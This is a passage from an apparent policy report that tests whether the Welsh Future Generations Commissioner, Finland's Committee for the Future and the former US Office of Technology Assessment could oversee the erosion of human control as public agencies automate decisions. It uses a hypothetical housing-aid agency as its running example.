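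The five ways of working would supply most of the questions.

| Way of working | Question for the council | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Long term | Could staff still decide applications without the system? | Staff numbers each year, and the results of any trial with the system switched off |
| Prevention | What is the council spending to preserve caseworkers' skills? | Training budgets and records of how many cases staff decide themselves |
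| Integration | Do wrongful refusals create work for other bodies? | Appeals, and data on refused families who later turn to health services |
| Collaboration | Do other councils see the same faults in the system? | Contracts and shared fault reports |
| Involvement | Did applicants and caseworkers have a say before the system began deciding? | Consultation records and the changes that followed |

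The council would have to hand over the information it holds, though data protection law might limit some of it to anonymous totals. The commissioner could not make the supplier produce its logs, and the council might claim that a legal duty of confidence covered the contract. It is also unclear whether the power to require information covers trials the council has never run, so the commissioner might only be able to recommend them.

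Suppose the commissioner recommends that the council keep 30 caseworkers and run the blind sample and the planted mistakes every year. The council might reply that its budget is a good reason to keep only 10, and that the supplier will check the system's accuracy instead. Both replies fit the exceptions. Journalists and councillors could point out that the supplier would be checking its own product, but the commissioner would have no further power to change the council's decision, and the refusals already sent to applicants would stand.

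The review would also be slow compared with the change it examined. Howe's review of the Welsh Government ran from January 2022 into 2023. If a review of the housing agency took as long, it would report in the fourth year, after most of the caseworkers had left.

### Remit, reach and information

The commissioner passes the *remit* test, because Walker has already taken up AI without waiting for a new law. An online summary of his strategy, *Cymru Can* (2024), lists AI and digital technology as an area of focus and calls for adoption that supports human rights, social well-being and fairness. It does not mention the gradual loss of human control, but the general duty allows him to add it. But work on AI depends on one person's reading of a broad phrase, and Walker's successor could drop it in 2030.

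The commissioner only partly meets the test of *reach*. The office oversees both the ministry that sets a savings target and the council that carries it out, which is rare for one overseer. It does not oversee UK government departments, including the one that pays most social security benefits in Wales. Police chiefs attend local partnership boards by invitation but are not on the Act's list of public bodies. Housing associations are not on it either, because they count as voluntary organisations. Ministers may add a body by regulations that the Senedd approves, but only if it exercises "functions of a public nature", and the Act would then cover only those functions. A company that decided housing applications under contract might qualify, but one that only sold the software probably would not.

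The commissioner again passes the *information* test in part. During a review the commissioner decides what is relevant, so a council can withhold only what the law exempts. The Act sets no penalty for refusing, but by Stokes and Smyth's reasoning a flat refusal would be much easier to challenge in court than the Cymer Afan closure, because the duty to provide information is definite. The larger gap is that the commissioner can require information only during a review. To track how many decisions each council automated each year, a commissioner would have to keep opening reviews, persuade ministers to create an indicator, or ask the councils to volunteer the figures.

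## Testing a commissioner: ten years of results in Wales

Whether public bodies answer the Welsh commissioner and whether the office can last depend on practice as well as law. Before each Senedd election, the commissioner and the Auditor General for Wales, who audits most of the country's public spending, must each report on how public bodies are applying the Act. Both reported in 2020 and April 2025, and a Senedd committee then examined the Act's first ten years.

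### What the assessors found

The Auditor General has the narrow task of examining whether public bodies follow the sustainable development principle when they set their objectives and take steps towards them. His office, Audit Wales, says this mostly means looking at how they set the objectives. His 2020 report, *So, what's different?*, fed into a 2021 Senedd inquiry into what was hindering the Act. The 2025 report, *No Time to Lose*, covered the following five years and, according to Audit Wales, drew on audits of housing, health and social care, the climate and nature emergency, and the basic functions of a well-run organisation.

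Adrian Crompton, the Auditor General, concluded in 2025 that the Act was changing conversations and influencing long-term plans and some everyday decisions. He also found that some bodies had given it "little or no explicit consideration", and thought it was not driving the system-wide change it was meant to bring. Derek Walker, the commissioner, published his own report the same day and said he was "frustrated at progress", according to the BBC's *Wales facing unrecognisable future, warns commissioner*.

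In *Fit for the Future?* (2026), the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee, with members from four parties, concluded that public bodies mostly meet their duties to plan and report, but that system-wide change "is proving to be elusive". From May to December 2025, the committee questioned witnesses on five days, received 59 written submissions and heard from nearly 350 members of the public. Its conclusion is only partly independent confirmation of Crompton's view, because the committee built on his report and Walker's. The committee also found the picture "largely unchanged" five years after the 2021 inquiry had asked ministers to simplify the overlapping partnerships through which Welsh public bodies work together.

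### What the Act caused

Hardly anyone claims to know how much of the good practice is due to the Act. Sophie Howe (the first commissioner), the Institute of Welsh Affairs (a think tank) and a national park authority all told the committee that a direct causal link is difficult to establish. Crompton said that judging value for money would be difficult, if not impossible. The Welsh Government brought in a research fellow to design an evaluation, but in December 2025 officials were still working out options and costs. They could not assume that a future minister would want the evaluation. Walker told the committee he would have expected to be much more closely involved.

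The best-known decision credited to the Act shows how hard it is to judge the Act's effect. In June 2019 Mark Drakeford, then First Minister, cancelled a six-lane motorway around Newport. Walker says the Act helped to stop it (Emily Price, 2026, *Future Generations Commissioner issues warning to Welsh Government over M4 plans*). But the cost had risen to more than £1.6 billion, and Drakeford thought the road would do irreversible damage to protected wildlife, so he might have cancelled it anyway. If the Act deserves 1 percent of the credit, its share of the money saved would cover about nine years of the commissioner's budget. Counting that as a benefit assumes the cancellation was right, but the inspector who ran the public inquiry had concluded that the road was in the public interest.

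An overseer of human agency would find its effect even harder to prove, since its successes would be losses that never happened.

The commissioner's office has better evidence for some smaller changes. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales reports that all 13 Public Services Boards, the local partnerships the Act set up, are now working on climate risk assessments, up from half before the 2025 report recommended it. The office chose which successes to list, and the boards may have had other reasons to act. Still, the recommendation was specific enough for anyone to check whether the boards followed it. A recommendation that every council have experienced staff decide a blind sample of automated cases each year would be just as easy to check.

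### What people know and what public bodies count

Most members of the public who spoke to the committee had barely heard of the Act. In a survey for Walker, nearly 80 percent of respondents said they understood it at least fairly well, but they were the office's stakeholders, the people most likely to know about it.

Once the committee's staff had explained the Act, participants said the best measure of its impact was whether they felt listened to. More often they felt ignored. One said the council listened only on minor matters, "like picking benches for a park". The Institute of Welsh Affairs compared public bodies' well-being strategies and found that involvement was one of the two ways of working they applied least. Anwen Elias of Aberystwyth University found evidence that bodies had made only simple changes to how they involve people, or none. These are bad signs for human agency, because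 involvement is the part of the Act closest to it. Councils that consult badly about something as visible as new housing are unlikely to do better with software that applicants never see.

The Act is also weak on measurement. Public bodies do not have to use the national indicators to monitor their own progress, and some do not link their objectives to the indicators. Walker told the committee that it is "impossible" to assess progress towards objectives because there is no common framework for setting and measuring them. One of his statutory tasks is to monitor whether public bodies are meeting their objectives, but they do not have to send him those objectives or their annual reports. He has asked for a law that would require them to send both.

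Neither Walker nor the committee wants a review of the indicators soon, because changing them often would make progress harder to judge. The previous government nevertheless told Crompton that it planned one. So an indicator on automated decisions might be added, but under current law a council could leave it out of its own monitoring.

The Act gives both Crompton's office and Walker's a part in checking on objectives, so they have also had to agree who does what. They did so in a memorandum of understanding, which the auditors say works because of the people involved. Crompton doubted that anyone designing the two roles from scratch would divide them this way. He wants the power to examine more broadly how bodies carry out the Act, and the committee supports him. That change could help an overseer of human agency, because auditors are used to checking staffing and spending figures.

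### A small office

The economist Calvin Jones told the committee that the commissioner has about £1.6 million a year to guide a public sector of almost £30 billion. That is about £29,000 for each of the 55 public bodies, and it also has to cover climate, health, culture, food and the Welsh language. In 2025–26 the office gave expert advice on 492 occasions, according to its report *A Year of Impact, Powering Change* (2026). Witnesses broadly thought the office good value, but one of this size could not track every automated decision in 55 organisations, so it would have to persuade them to test their own.

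Section 20 reviews cost extra, and the office used to save money for the years when it planned one. Walker told the committee that new accounting rules no longer allow him to hold reserves, and Howe said that commissioners rely on ministers to fund reviews, including reviews of the ministers themselves. The committee called the situation "unacceptable" and wanted the government to fix it before the Senedd dissolved in April 2026. Senedd terms have also been cut from five years to four, so the reports due before each election will take up more of the office's time.

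Walker announced a third review in July 2026, according to Business News Wales' *Wales Must Act Now on Energy for People and Planet* (2026). It will examine how ministers and public bodies plan energy policy and infrastructure. The office has now opened three reviews in about ten years. At that rate, automated decisions would have to compete with every other long-term problem in Wales for one review every three years or so.

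### How ministers replied

The commissioner's *Future Generations Report 2025* (2025) made 50 recommendations, 46 of them to the Welsh Government. Ministers had no legal duty to reply, but did so in July 2025. Jane Hutt (2026), the minister then responsible for the Act, issued revised replies on 24 March 2026, weeks before the election. The Welsh Government (2026) used the following labels.

| Reply | Number | Example | The government's explanation |
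|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted | 6 | Make the public sector free of deforestation by 2028 | Government buyers use a tool that alerts them to the risk |
| Accept | 12 | Appoint a "futures champion" in every public body | An existing team will take on the role in the government |
| Accept in principle | 12 | Keep responsibility for the Act with the First Minister | Another minister has it, and the next First Minister will decide |
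| Considering for the future | 12 | Review the Act | Ministers will wait for the Senedd inquiry |
| Not applicable | 3 | Set up a commission on AI | An advisory group already exists |
| Reject | 1 | Ring-fence funding for prevention | It would limit institutions' control over their budgets |

The labels on the government's responses make it look more receptive than its explanations do. A tool that alerts buyers to deforestation, for instance, does not make a supply chain free of it. "Accept in principle" can mean that nothing changes for now. All three "not applicable" replies concern recommendations that plainly apply to the government, which preferred another course. For example, Walker wanted public bodies to set their budgets against the national indicators, and ministers answered that requiring this might limit flexibility. The government rejected only 1 recommendation in 46 outright,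 but judging by its explanations, it effectively turned down more.

In the AI recommendation, number 33, Walker asked the government to set up a commission "to examine AI's impact across public services, workforce planning, and digital infrastructure". He also wanted a clear national direction for ethical and responsible use of AI. The government replied that it had already formed a Strategic AI Advisory Group and had helped to write ethical guidelines for public bodies.

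This answers the request for a national direction reasonably well, but it leaves out the examination. Guidelines set out how a council should use AI. A commission could have found out how many decisions councils had already handed over and whether staff could still take them back. Of all Walker's recommendations, this one came nearest to the work of an overseer of human agency, and the government set it aside in a single sentence. The housing-aid agency could answer a critical report the same way, by pointing to its ethics policy, regardless of what its ten remaining caseworkers were able to do.

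The commissioner's office also counts responses from 50 other public bodies, or 89 percent of them. By mid-2026 they had adopted 22 percent of the recommendations and accepted another 30 percent.

Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party, formed a government in May 2026 and inherited these replies. Walker planned to ask the new government for an updated set by 1 November. The party's manifesto had promised to review the Act and work with the commissioner to make sure it delivers "meaningful, measurable change". Wales247 reports that Walker welcomed the government's early commitments to a national food strategy, greater Welsh ownership of renewable energy and targets for restoring nature. The next Future Trends Report, due by May 2027, would be a good place to study automated decisions. The outgoing government saw the report as a chance to rethink how Wales uses foresight, learning from Finland,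 Singapore, Scotland and Portugal, but its reply did not promise that the report would cover AI.

### The commissioner's work on AI

The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026) gives AI its own section, next to food. Walker's most prominent intervention on AI came in November 2026, when he called for a pause on approvals of new AI data centres in Wales until national guidance is in place. According to Stephen Price's *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres*, Walker wants the guidance to explain how the Act applies to AI infrastructure, require public assessments of the effects on water, energy and land, and involve communities early. A poll for Walker's office had found that 66 percent of people in Wales worry about the effect of data centres on natural resources.

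The government did not agree to a pause. It said that it was developing a planning policy, that it would publish an update before the end of the year, and that existing planning and environmental rules provided robust checks.

The episode shows that a commissioner can get a public answer from ministers about a new technology. It also shows which questions about AI reach him most easily. The pupils he met that week asked about water, electricity and wildlife, which suit an Act that grew out of environmental policy. A data centre needs planning permission, which gives people a chance to object, but they get no such chance when the housing agency goes from ranking applications to deciding them. Walker's demands for transparency and accountability would apply well to automated decisions, but so far he has made them only about data centres.

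### Persuasion or enforcement

Many witnesses complained that the Act lacks strong means of enforcement. Hutt told the committee that giving people no enforceable rights against public bodies was an "intentional policy choice", meant to promote better decisions. The office reflects that choice. Marie Brousseau-Navarro, the deputy commissioner, distinguishes three kinds of Welsh commissioner. Regulators, such as the Welsh Language Commissioner, set and check legal standards. Champions, such as the Children's Commissioner, defend the rights of a particular group. Walker is a promoter, who encourages and advises. He calls this the weakest kind.

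Several people who know the Act well would keep it without penalties. Jane Davidson, a former minister who was among its original proponents, opposes them and sees the Act as a constitutional framework, though she would like more section 20 reviews. Howe said the threat of a review had sometimes been enough to make a body act. Hutt said reviews can influence other legislation. The Institute of Welsh Affairs, however, found it unclear whether reviews had led to any change, and the committee called them effective without saying what they had changed.

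Health bodies, a council and an official from the environmental regulator also preferred persuasion, fearing that stricter enforcement would replace collaboration with mere compliance. The commissioner oversees most of these organisations, so their view is unsurprising, but their worry is serious for AI. Suppose the housing agency tests its caseworkers by planting wrong decisions in their queue and finds that they miss most of them. If the commissioner could use that result in court, the agency would have a good reason never to run the test. An overseer that relies on organisations to report such results candidly might therefore learn less if it could punish them for what they report.

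Critics reply that public bodies have had ten years of encouragement. Wales Environment Link, a network of environmental charities, accepted that advice was important at the start but said that firmer measures must now replace it. Wales already plans stronger oversight for the environment. Hitchcock (2026), in *The Welsh Government's new Programme must go further to restore nature*, welcomes a planned independent office that would hold public authorities to account when they miss environmental targets. A similar office for human agency would have no comparable targets to enforce.

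The committee found opinion fairly evenly split and chose a middle course. In recommendation 7, it asked the government to strengthen accountability under the Act and consider letting the commissioner start legal challenges to decisions that go against the Act's principles and goals. The commissioner would be a better-informed claimant than a group of parents, but the Act's vaguest duties would remain vague, and judges have so far refused to let challenges based on them go ahead. Howe suggested a narrower power to go to court when a body fails to comply with a section 20 review, along with a formal right to follow up. An overseer would probably get more from Howe's version, because a judge can tell much more easily whether a council has handed over its staffing figures than whether its software conflicts with the goal of a more equal Wales.

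### Reply and durability

The commissioner passes the *reply* test only for section 20 reviews. There have been three of these in ten years, so public bodies have been obliged to answer very few questions. Replies to everything else, including the AI recommendation, are voluntary. Most bodies have replied anyway, so an overseer in this post could usually expect an answer. If the answer was "not applicable", though, the overseer could do little except complain in public or open a review.

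The office's *durability* has been better than its legal protection would suggest. The commissioner's seven-year term is longer than a Senedd term, and only the Senedd can abolish the post. The office has survived Brexit, the pandemic and, in 2026, a new government led by a party that had never led one in Wales before. But ministers still appoint the commissioner and set the budget, and the office has no reserves to cover a shortfall. A government that disliked a report on its software could cut the budget so that the office couldn't afford the next review, without repealing any law.

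In recommendation 8, the committee addresses this weakness by asking ministers to solve the reserves problem at once and, in the longer term, to consider giving the Senedd responsibility for appointing and funding the commissioner. The aim is to change the law by early 2029, in time for Walker's successor. The committee also wants a rapid review of the whole Act, with draft findings by June 2027 and any changes in force before the 2030 election. If the government keeps to that timetable, a commissioner who starts asking ministers how many decisions they have handed to software will do so while those ministers are deciding the office's powers and funding.

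## Testing a parliamentary committee: Finland

Unlike a commissioner, a committee of members of parliament does not depend on ministers for appointment, money and powers. Before the May 2026 election, Derek Walker, the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, asked the Senedd to set up a Committee for the Future, citing those in Finland and Lithuania. He argued that it would strengthen scrutiny and help the public understand how government deals with the long term. The Finnish committee has existed for more than thirty years, so it has a long record to judge.

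### How the committee works

The Eduskunta, Finland's parliament, formed the committee to answer the government's first Report on the Future. Its 17 members come from across the parties. In spring 2026 the chair, Anna Kontula of the Left Alliance, and the vice-chair, Timo Harakka of the Social Democrats, both belonged to the opposition. A committee counsel and a permanent adviser serve as its secretaries.

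The Committee for the Future seldom receives bills. Its two formal duties are to prepare parliament's answers to the Report on the Future and to the government's report on the United Nations' 2030 development goals, and it chooses the rest of its work. Its *Strategic foresight report from the Commission 2020* (2021), a statement on European Union policy, describes a duty to identify developments early enough for politicians to influence them. The committee also acts as parliament's internal think tank and assesses how technology affects society, which several other parliaments assign to an office of analysts. It has commissioned studies of blockchain, gene technology, artificial intelligence and the social conflicts that new technologies cause.

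The committee can still comment on matters that other committees handle. In 2024, for example, it used an opinion on a government bill to suggest a law protecting the well-being of future generations. But it lets other opportunities pass and, according to minutes from 2026, took no action on European Union matters sent to it. At another meeting that year, only four members were present at the roll call, too few for a valid meeting, though others came for later items.

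### The Report on the Future

Each government submits a Report on the Future in two parts during its four-year term. Officials from all the ministries write the first part without political guidance, describing possible futures. For the second, the government picks a theme and proposes what to do about it. The committee hears experts and drafts an answer, and the full parliament votes on it.

The first part of the latest report reached parliament in September 2025. It draws on an almost 500-page survey that identifies 26 forces of change, and on 40 organised discussions with members of the public. Its four scenarios for 2045 describe a world of cooperation, one of technology giants, one of rival blocs and one that is breaking down. It also describes four possible courses for each of 14 uncertainties, including one course in which large companies have power over democracy and the rule of law.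 The ministries were therefore willing to consider that people might lose influence over their own state.

The committee (Tulevaisuusvaliokunta in Finnish) lists nearly 60 experts who gave evidence in its report on this document, *Valtioneuvoston tulevaisuusselonteon ensimmäinen osa* ("The first part of the government's Report on the Future", 2026). Parliament invited 16 other committees to comment, and 7 did. The committees on constitutional law, legal affairs, administration, and social affairs and health were among the 9 that did not, although most questions about automated decisions on citizens would fall to them.

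The experts praised the quality of the ministries' work but regretted that it did not indicate how likely each scenario was. Some pointed out an omission that matters more for human agency, which is that the work did not consider whose freedom to act would shrink in each scenario, because it described the world through states and large structures instead of people's daily lives. The committee accepted part of the criticism and recommended using discussions with civil society to examine what the scenarios would mean for ordinary people.

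Parliament adopted eight demands on the government on 27 May 2026. The first would reverse the order of the two parts. The government would choose its theme at the start of the term, with time left to act on it, and the scenarios would be ready about a year before an election, when parties are writing their programmes. The committee expected the present government's second part only at the end of the spring 2026 session, less than a year before the next election.

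Prime Minister Petteri Orpo responded to the committee in person during the debate, which is rare for bodies that study the long term. According to the record, Eduskunta's *Framtidsredogörelse, del 1* (2026), he supported the new order and said that such a paper would have been valuable in his own coalition talks. He also thought a law on responsibility between generations was at least worth studying. Another of the demands asks the government to promote such a law, and Harakka told parliament that all the party groups on the committee were preparing a bill for it together.

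### What happened to the questions about AI

The committee chose AI as one of seven themes for closer study. Its members focused on how AI might steer people's thinking, the spread of AI agents (systems that can act with some independence), and jobs for young people.

Several experts came close to the subject of human agency. They expected AI agents to let people apply for any public service in one conversation, at any hour, without knowing which office is responsible. But if an agent makes a decision on its own, it is hard to say whether its maker, the firm that built it into the service or the user should answer for it. Another warning was that when public bodies and companies all rely on a few suppliers, a fault, update or decision at one supplier could affect dozens or hundreds of processes at once.

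An employment expert reported that in the United States early-career employment had fallen by 16 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI, but that no such fall was visible in Finland or Denmark. Young people have usually entered a profession by doing its routine work, and checking what an AI system produces often takes experience. If the routine work disappears, the training it provides may disappear too. An agency that wanted to restore human judgement after ten years of automation might then find nobody qualified to hire.

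Little of this survived in the demands that parliament adopted. In Eduskunta's letter of the same title (2026), which informs the government of the vote, only one demand mentions AI. In it, parliament asks the government to prepare better for the changes AI brings, and for uncertainty and continual crises in general. The demand does not mention responsibility for what agents decide, and a minister could satisfy it by pointing to almost any strategy or training course. By contrast, the demand about the order of the reports specifies what the government should produce and when, so anyone can check whether it complies.

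### The Radical Technology Inquirer

The committee's best-known work on technology is the Radical Technology Inquirer, a method it began to develop in 2012. The method follows a hundred emerging technologies and assesses how they might affect society. According to *Humanoid robots from now to 2040's* (Björkroth, Jussila and colleagues, 2025), these effects soon became its main focus.

Its record is respectable. The 2013 edition ranked open data and big data as likely to have the greatest impact, and the 2018 edition put neural networks and deep learning first, four years before ChatGPT made them famous. That first place is more impressive than inclusion alone, because any list of a hundred technologies will include some that succeed.

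*Societal transformations 2026* (Björkroth, Linturi and colleagues, 2026) begins with a list of 100 "anticipated radical technologies" in twelve groups. Each entry describes a set of related technologies that together could remove a technical, economic, institutional or operational bottleneck. It also cites sources and assesses how mature the technology is.

The researchers next link the technologies to social change, using 20 "global value-producing networks", which are broad functions of society such as passenger transport, health care, acquiring information and power structures. They score each technology's potential effect on each network against set criteria, so a complete table has 2,000 cells. They then describe how the dominant regime in each network, meaning the usual way of doing things, might give way to a challenger. In health care, for example, the dominant regime might be treatment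 in hospitals and the challenger diagnosis at home.

The committee previewed the results in its April report, naming the three technologies it expected to most change how society creates value over 20 years: worldwide broadband, AI agents that work together, and reliable AI systems. It noted that all three would embed AI more deeply in society.

The method does touch on human control, since power structures are one of the 20 networks and reliable AI is near the top of the list. But it is poorly suited to detecting a loss of control. It looks for constraints that technology can remove, and a caseworker who has to read every application counts as an operational constraint. If AI agents replaced the caseworker, the change could earn a high score for impact whether or not anyone could still overrule them. The Inquirer could help an overseer guess which public services will delegate decisions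 next. It would be much less useful for learning what people lose when that happens, and no use for finding out whether a particular agency has already done it.

### Using AI to watch AI

Generative AI carried out most steps of the 2026 edition. A pilot in 2024 and 2025 had used it to assess the effects of one technology, humanoid robots, according to *Radical Technology Inquirer*, a page from EPTA, the network of Europe's parliamentary technology assessment bodies. By the end of the pilot, AI systems that search and read many sources on their own had become good enough to scan for new technologies as well. The full study aimed partly to find out how far AI could support the whole process under explicit rules.

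The study has a 90-page summary and more than 2,000 pages of appendices. Björkroth and colleagues designed the appendices mainly for AI systems to read. Risto Linturi, a co-author, built a customised version of ChatGPT that answers questions about the material, and anyone with a free account can use it. Björkroth and colleagues warn that the quality of the answers varies between AI models, even with identical data and instructions.

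The committee had already experimented with AI in 2021, when it put questions about sustainable development to GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT, at one of its meetings. Members found that the model could take on different profiles and argue like people with different attitudes. The committee said it might be the first in any parliament to consult an AI system in a hearing. However, GPT-3 was not a witness in the usual sense, because nobody could later hold it accountable for its evidence.

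The 2021 statement also lists five ways AI could help with foresight. It could find early signs of change in large collections of data such as patents, group those signs, help condense many possible futures into a few scenarios, watch for signposts that a scenario is coming true, and suggest odd connections that would not occur to people. Watching for signposts would help an overseer most. In a scenario where machines decide most benefit claims, one signpost would be the share of refusals that no person had read. Software could collect that figure from every agency each month, provided the agencies recorded it.

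Using AI for most of the study itself is riskier. A member who doubts a score will probably ask the chatbot rather than search 2,000 pages. The housing-aid caseworkers began to depend on their system in much the same way. A model may also have blind spots about AI that its users share, because they get much of their information from similar models. Here, the most convenient way to read the evidence also comes from a company whose products an overseer would have to examine.

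Some of these concerns have good answers. The entries cite sources, the whole package is public, and anyone can load it into a different company's model and compare the results. Two officials could hardly have scored 2,000 combinations themselves. No evidence suggests that using AI distorted the findings, but the committee could check with the same test that would work at the housing agency. Experts who had not seen the AI's scores could judge a random sample of 100 cells, and the committee could publish how often they disagreed with the AI. Repeating this with each new edition would also show whether the committee's own people could still do the work.

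### Influence on laws and on members

The political scientists Vesa Koskimaa and Tapio Raunio, who have also studied the spread of similar committees to other parliaments, find that the Finnish committee has little influence on legislation. This is unsurprising given its position. Some of the experts who advised the committee in 2021 doubted that other committees and the government took enough notice of its findings. They discussed whether parliament should have to consult the committee on matters that greatly affect the future, as it does the Constitutional Law Committee on the constitution. The committee replied that it worked on its own initiative, and that a more formal role would make its results more useful to everyone.

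A study the committee commissioned in 2020 pointed to the same weakness. It found that foresight reports had anticipated pandemics and large data breaches, but that this knowledge had not reached the people who could have used it. In 2026 several ministries told the committee that they did not systematically connect their scenarios with budgets, and that financial planning still relied largely on past figures. In some ministries, leaders did not require officials to think about the future at all, so other work took priority.

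Parliament has changed how the government studies the future more than what the government does about it. In 2022 Parliament asked for all the ministries to prepare the first part of the next report together, and they did. It also asked the government to improve its assessments of how new laws would affect later generations. Four years later, experts were still recommending such assessments to the committee, and the government's report listed them among the things to be done.

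Defenders of the committee value it for educating members and building agreement, which counting amended laws would not measure. Many members pass through it, and only two of the 17 who took part in the 2021 statement took part in the 2026 report. Joakim Strand, who chaired the committee in 2021, became a minister in 2024, and Antti Lindtman, then a member, went on to lead the Social Democrats. In the May 2026 debate, Eeva-Johanna Eloranta, a current member, said that control of data and ownership of algorithms were questions of power, and that the state must understand the technology it buys. Harakka reported back to the committee from an AI summit in India in early 2026.

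This evidence is encouraging but weak, because ambitious politicians might have reached high office without the committee, and Eloranta might have held her views before joining it. A fair test would compare members with similar colleagues who never sat on the committee, for example on the questions each group asks ministers about automated decisions.

The evidence of agreement is stronger. Members of eight parties took part in the final decision on the 2026 report. In *Sosialidemokraattisen eduskuntaryhmän ryhmäpuhe 21.10.2025*, a speech for his party, Harakka (2025) called the joint foresight work a national treasure, although his opponents were in government. Such agreement could protect an overseer's work from a change of government. Its drawback is that eight parties can easily support a demand to "improve preparedness" for AI but would find it harder to support a demand to keep a minimum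 number of caseworkers.

The committee is well regarded abroad. It organised the first world meeting of such committees in 2022, and Chile, Uruguay and Lithuania have committees of their own. Harakka told parliament that the European Commission had cited the Finnish committee in its 2026 strategy on fairness between generations. But the committee's spread is poor evidence that it works, because other countries may copy it for being cheap and offending nobody.

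### The housing agency before the committee

Suppose the housing-aid agency is Finnish, and a member of the committee hears in the third year that its AI system has begun to decide applications. The committee could start an inquiry at once and invite the head of the agency, a caseworker, a tenants' group, the supplier and the responsible minister. Section 47 of the Finnish constitution requires ministers to give committees the information they need from public authorities, so the committee could probably obtain the staffing figures and the share of decisions that caseworkers had changed.

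The committee would be no more able than the Welsh commissioner to get the supplier's logs or any trial results. It could commission researchers to have experienced caseworkers decide a blind sample of cases, but only if the agency cooperated. The committee's two officials could not run such a study themselves while also preparing reports on food policy, the Arctic and the climate.

The committee would also need different witnesses. The experts who gave evidence in 2025 and 2026 came mostly from ministries, universities, research institutes and consultancies. The committee discussed agents that would handle applications, but its witness list includes nobody from Kela, the agency that pays housing allowance, or from any AI company. A caseworker could have told members things about delegation that a futures researcher would not know.

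If the committee published its findings as a study, nobody would have to answer them. To get an answer, it would need to persuade parliament to adopt a demand, most likely in its response to the next Report on the Future. The first part of the latest report took eight months to get from the government to a vote. With unlucky timing, the committee could wait a year or two for the next report, and by then the agency would have ten caseworkers left.

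But a demand from parliament could do more than a recommendation to one council. Parliament could ask the government to make every agency that automates benefit decisions run the blind sample each year and publish the results. Ministers could not reply that the matter was outside their control, because they set the agencies' budgets and can propose laws. The committee would be slower than the Welsh commissioner to find out about a particular agency, but it could try to change the rules for all of them.

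### Where the committee passes

The committee passes the *remit* test more clearly than the commissioner does. Assessing the effects of technology is one of its main tasks, and it picks its own subjects, so it could examine AI's effects on human agency without a new law or a loose interpretation of an existing one. It might still choose not to, since it had to divide its attention among seven themes in 2026, most of them about the environment or world politics.

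The committee partly passes the test of *reach*. It can question ministers from every department and hear from anyone willing to come, but it has no inspectors in local offices and cannot force private suppliers to disclose information.

It also passes the *information* test only in part. Unlike the Welsh commissioner, the committee can use its constitutional right to information without opening a formal review. But the right covers only what authorities already have, and a committee with two officials is unlikely to collect the same figures from many agencies every year. Parliament would have to ask the government to collect them.

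Finland partly passes the *reply* test. Section 46 of the constitution requires the government to report every year on what it has done in response to parliament's decisions, so a demand that parliament adopts will get a public answer. The government has no such duty to respond to the committee's own studies. Its answer is also only as precise as the demand, and the demand on AI leaves room for a vague reply. A committee can at least question the minister who gives the answer. If the Senedd had such a committee, its members could have asked why the Welsh Government thought Walker's proposal for a commission on AI was "not applicable".

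*Durability* is the committee's greatest strength. The government neither appoints its members nor sets its budget, and only parliament could close it, by changing its own rules. It has been permanent since 2000, under very different governments. Its interest in a subject may not last, because the members change with elections and a new chair may care about something else. The same two officials served as secretaries in 2021 and in 2026, and one of them, Maria Höyssä, also helped to write the AI-assisted Inquirer. To follow a slow loss of human agency over several parliaments, the committee would depend heavily on people like them to remember the starting figures.

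## Testing an office inside the legislature: the US Office of Technology Assessment

Finland's committee studies technology with the help of two officials. The United States Congress once employed about 140 people for similar work in its Office of Technology Assessment. It also gave the office's governing board the power to order private companies to hand over documents, which neither the Finnish committee nor the Welsh commissioner has. Congress still closed the office in 1995 by leaving it out of a spending bill. An overseer built on the same plan could learn a great deal about how agencies use AI, but a legislature could close it in a single budget.

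### How the office made an assessment

In the 1972 House debate on founding the office, Representative Chuck Mosher complained that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020). The Technology Assessment Act, which became law that October, required the office to provide early indications of a technology's probable good and bad effects, including social and political ones.

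The chair of any congressional committee could request an assessment, personally or on behalf of the committee's senior minority member or a majority of its members. The office's board could also request one, and the director could start one after consulting the board. Anyone else in Congress who wanted an assessment had to persuade one of these people.

The board then had to approve the study, according to the Transformer article *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. Six senators and six representatives sat on the board, three from each party in each chamber, along with the director, who had no vote. Neither party could approve a study alone, since a party-line vote would tie. The board also appointed the director for up to six years and could dismiss them early.

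Once a study was under way, the staff hired specialist contractors and set up an advisory panel of experts and interested parties. Outside reviewers commented on the work. Panel members did not have to endorse the result, and the office alone took responsibility for it.

The finished report described the options open to Congress, usually without recommending one. Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in 2006 that this suited Congress because many members do not want experts to tell them what to do, but do want a trustworthy account of the pros and cons of each option.

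The office's annual budget grew from $2 million in 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995. Congress capped its staff at 143 from 1985, and contractors did much of the remaining work. The office produced about 750 publications, or some 33 a year, counting background papers and workshop proceedings as well as full assessments. A full assessment usually took eighteen months to two years.

### "The Electronic Supervisor"

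The Office of Technology Assessment came closest to the subject of human agency in *The Electronic Supervisor* (1987), a study of how employers used computers to measure and control office work. The House Committee on Government Operations and a Judiciary subcommittee responsible for civil and constitutional rights requested the study. Its 17-member advisory panel included people from IBM, the American Civil Liberties Union, a federal employees' union, an association of working women and, without a regular seat, the National Security Agency.

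The analysts examined three practices. Some employers had computers record how many keystrokes a worker made or how long each transaction took. Supervisors listened in on workers' calls with customers, and new equipment had made this silent, so the worker and the customer might not know. Telephone systems logged the time, length and destination of every call, mostly to control costs.

The analysts estimated that computer statistics already determined part or all of the evaluation of about 6 million office workers, although elsewhere in the report they gave a range of 4 to 6 million. Computers collected such statistics on many millions more, but managers did not yet use them in evaluations. Those workers' employers could therefore start evaluating them by computer without buying anything new. The housing-aid agency similarly used a system it already had when it moved from ranking applications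 to deciding them.

The analysts concluded that computer monitoring seldom invaded privacy in the strict legal sense, because supervisors had always been able to observe most of the activities it counted. They thought the central issues were fairness, dignity, autonomy and control. Workers tended to resent monitoring when managers imposed it without explanation or used it to enforce harsh quotas, but in some workplaces they accepted it as a fairer basis for evaluation. The analysts also found that existing research could not separate the effects of monitoring on stress from those of workload, lighting or badly designed jobs.

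American law did not require employers to monitor staff fairly or consult them about work standards unless a union contract covered the point. Fewer than 20 percent of office workers belonged to a union, and many union contracts left the choice of technology to management, which limited unions' influence.

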